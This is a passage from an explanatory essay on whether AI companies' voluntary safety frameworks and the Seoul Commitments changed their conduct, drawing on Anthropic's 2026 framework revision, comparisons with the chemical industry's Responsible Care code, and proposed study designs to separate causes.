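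The reasoning is sound for a single company. If a rival's model already gives amateurs the same help with a weapon, holding back a second model achieves little. But if several companies reason this way, one careless release gives a second developer grounds to relax its standards, and a third can then point to both. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measured risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could let standards weaken collectively. OpenAI's conditions would slow this process, but OpenAI itself decides whether they are met.

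Anthropic went further in February 2026 with version 3.0 of its framework. Since 2023 it had promised to pause training if its safety measures could not keep up with its models' capabilities. The new version replaced this with a narrower commitment to delay development if Anthropic believed both that it was ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and added regular risk reports and a public roadmap of safety goals.

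Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. It also said that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, that a single company might be unable to meet the strictest security requirements, and that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped.

These are serious reasons, and some of them were predictable in 2023. But a promise to pause matters most when competitors do not pause, so a company that drops it because of competition gives it up in the situation it was meant for. The Seoul signatories had allowed for their approaches to change with the science, which covers Anthropic's point about unclear tests but not its point about competitors. Still, openly abandoning a promise may be better than quietly ignoring it when the time comes, because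 governments can at least stop relying on it.

Stelling and colleagues, whose study predates version 3.0, found that some commitments had weakened over time "without clear justification". They recommended change logs with reasons, because without them outsiders can't easily tell a sensible update from a retreat. Anthropic's removal of insider threats from a security standard in 2025, days before a major release, shows why telling them apart is difficult even when a company gives a reason. Anthropic explained its 2026 revision at length, but nobody outside the company had the power to reject the change.

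### Why companies wrote frameworks at all

Three of the twelve companies with safety frameworks had one before the Seoul summit. Anthropic published its first in September 2023 and OpenAI in December 2023, so the Seoul Commitments cannot have caused either. Google DeepMind published its first on 17 May 2024, four days before the companies announced the Commitments, and probably timed it for the summit. Naver and Magic published theirs that summer, and the other seven companies published theirs in early 2025.

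| Possible cause | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| The Seoul promise | Seven first frameworks appeared around the February 2025 deadline | Eight signatories published none; Magic wrote its framework before it signed |
| Expected law | The EU code's first draft called for frameworks in November 2024 | No law yet required one in February 2025 |
| Customers | Amazon, Microsoft and Cohere sell AI to cautious businesses | So do IBM and Mistral, which published none |
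| Reputation | Most of the best-known American developers published one | Bad publicity has not moved Mistral |
| Imitation | Later frameworks use the thresholds and safeguards of earlier ones | It explains the contents better than the date |

The timing is the best evidence that the summit had an effect. Seven companies published within a few weeks of each other, which a general wish to reassure customers or prepare for regulation is unlikely to explain. Microsoft and Amazon also presented their frameworks as fulfilling the Seoul promise. However, the deadline may only have led the companies to publish sooner, since the EU code and California's SB 53 would soon have given most of them a reason to write frameworks anyway.

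All twelve companies on METR's list had signed by February 2025, and well-known developers that never signed, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, are not on it. This is weak evidence that signing led companies to publish frameworks, because companies choose whether to sign, and those already willing to write a framework had less reason to refuse. Location also seems to matter. Nine of the eleven American signatories published a framework, compared with three of the nine from elsewhere. All of them had made the same promise, so something else must explain the gap, perhaps American public scrutiny, or employees and investors who cared about the issue.

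Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public evaluation, particularly when their reputation affects recruitment or relations with regulators. If so, the Seoul promise may have worked through reputational pressure, by giving journalists and watchdog groups a standard to measure companies against.

The codes' effect on companies' conduct is harder to find than their effect on paperwork. Wang and colleagues warned that a public commitment can create the illusion of significant action when a company has changed nothing. They wanted companies to report how a promise changed what they would otherwise have done, but none of the main codes includes this kind of reporting.

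Comparing companies' conduct before and after legal duties began does not give a clear answer either. The late and missing reports in the table all date from before the EU's duties began on 2 August 2025. Five days later, OpenAI released GPT-5 and its safety report on the same day, but it had done the same for several earlier models, so the law may not be the reason. California's law, in force since January 2026, lets developers weaken their frameworks, so it did not stop Anthropic from dropping its pause commitment that February.

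### Lessons from the chemical industry

Researchers have better data on Responsible Care, a safety and environmental code that the American chemical industry's trade association adopted in 1988. Four years earlier, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and the industry feared stricter regulation. The association required its members to accept the code, but at first it used no outside audits and imposed hardly any penalties.

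King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed about 3,600 plants owned by some 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They used the emissions that the law required plants to report to the government, and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Members of Responsible Care improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because companies can benefit from the reputation of membership without doing what it requires.

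The result might only mean that a different kind of company joined. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) addressed this by predicting which companies would join from regulatory pressure and other company characteristics, which helps separate the effect of joining from the reasons for it. They estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% across 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001.

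The same two researchers found the opposite for accidents, estimating in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a 69% reduction. A likely reason is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while pollution mostly harms neighbours.

If AI companies behave similarly, codes should work best for measures that also protect the developer, such as securing model weights against theft, and worst for a long pause, which mainly protects the public. The retreat from pause commitments fits this pattern. The comparison is imperfect because a chemical plant's emissions are routine and measurable, while the worst AI harms may never happen or may happen only once. But it gives some reason to doubt that a code with wide membership and no sanctions has improved its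 members' behaviour.

### A study that could separate the causes

The chemical studies were possible because the law required members and non-members to report the same emissions. AI researchers have no equivalent dataset, but they could build part of one from public records. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, compiled a list of 375 model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026 to investigate whether regulation had delayed them. Researchers could add developers that never signed a code to this list, and record for each release when the safety report appeared, who tested the model beforehand, and whether the developer followed its own framework.

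They could then compare how signatories and non-signatories changed after a promise:

**estimated effect = change among signatories − change among non-signatories**

Suppose that signatories published a safety report on release day for 40% of their models before Seoul and 70% afterwards, while non-signatories went from 20% to 35%. Signatories rose by 30 percentage points and non-signatories by 15, so the estimated effect of the promise is 15 points. This estimate is valid only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the promise, which is doubtful because the non-signatories include many Chinese developers with different customers and regulators. Researchers could test the assumption by checking whether the groups' rates were already diverging before May 2024.

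New laws offer further comparisons. If reports become more punctual only after a legal duty takes effect, the law is the more likely cause. If they become more punctual as soon as the legislature passes the law, companies are probably preparing for it. California's heavier duties begin at $500 million in annual revenue, so researchers could also compare developers just above and just below that threshold. But there may be too few companies close to it for a reliable result, and large developers tend to adopt one policy for all their markets, which leaves few unaffected by any law.

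Because there are few frontier developers, internal evidence would probably reveal more than statistics. Dated drafts, budget requests and board minutes could show whether a company hired testers or delayed a model because of the Seoul promise, a lawyer's advice about EU rules, or a customer's demand. Companies rarely publish such documents, but investigations by regulators and courts may make some public.

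A regulator with the power to inspect models could also run an experiment. It could choose at random which releases to audit in depth, tell developers which ones it had chosen, and compare how closely they followed their frameworks for those releases and for the rest. To make the comparison, it would need a lighter check on every release, and it would have to keep the power to investigate any release that looked dangerous. The experiment would test whether outside verification makes companies keep their current promises, though it could not establish what the Seoul promise achieved in 2024.
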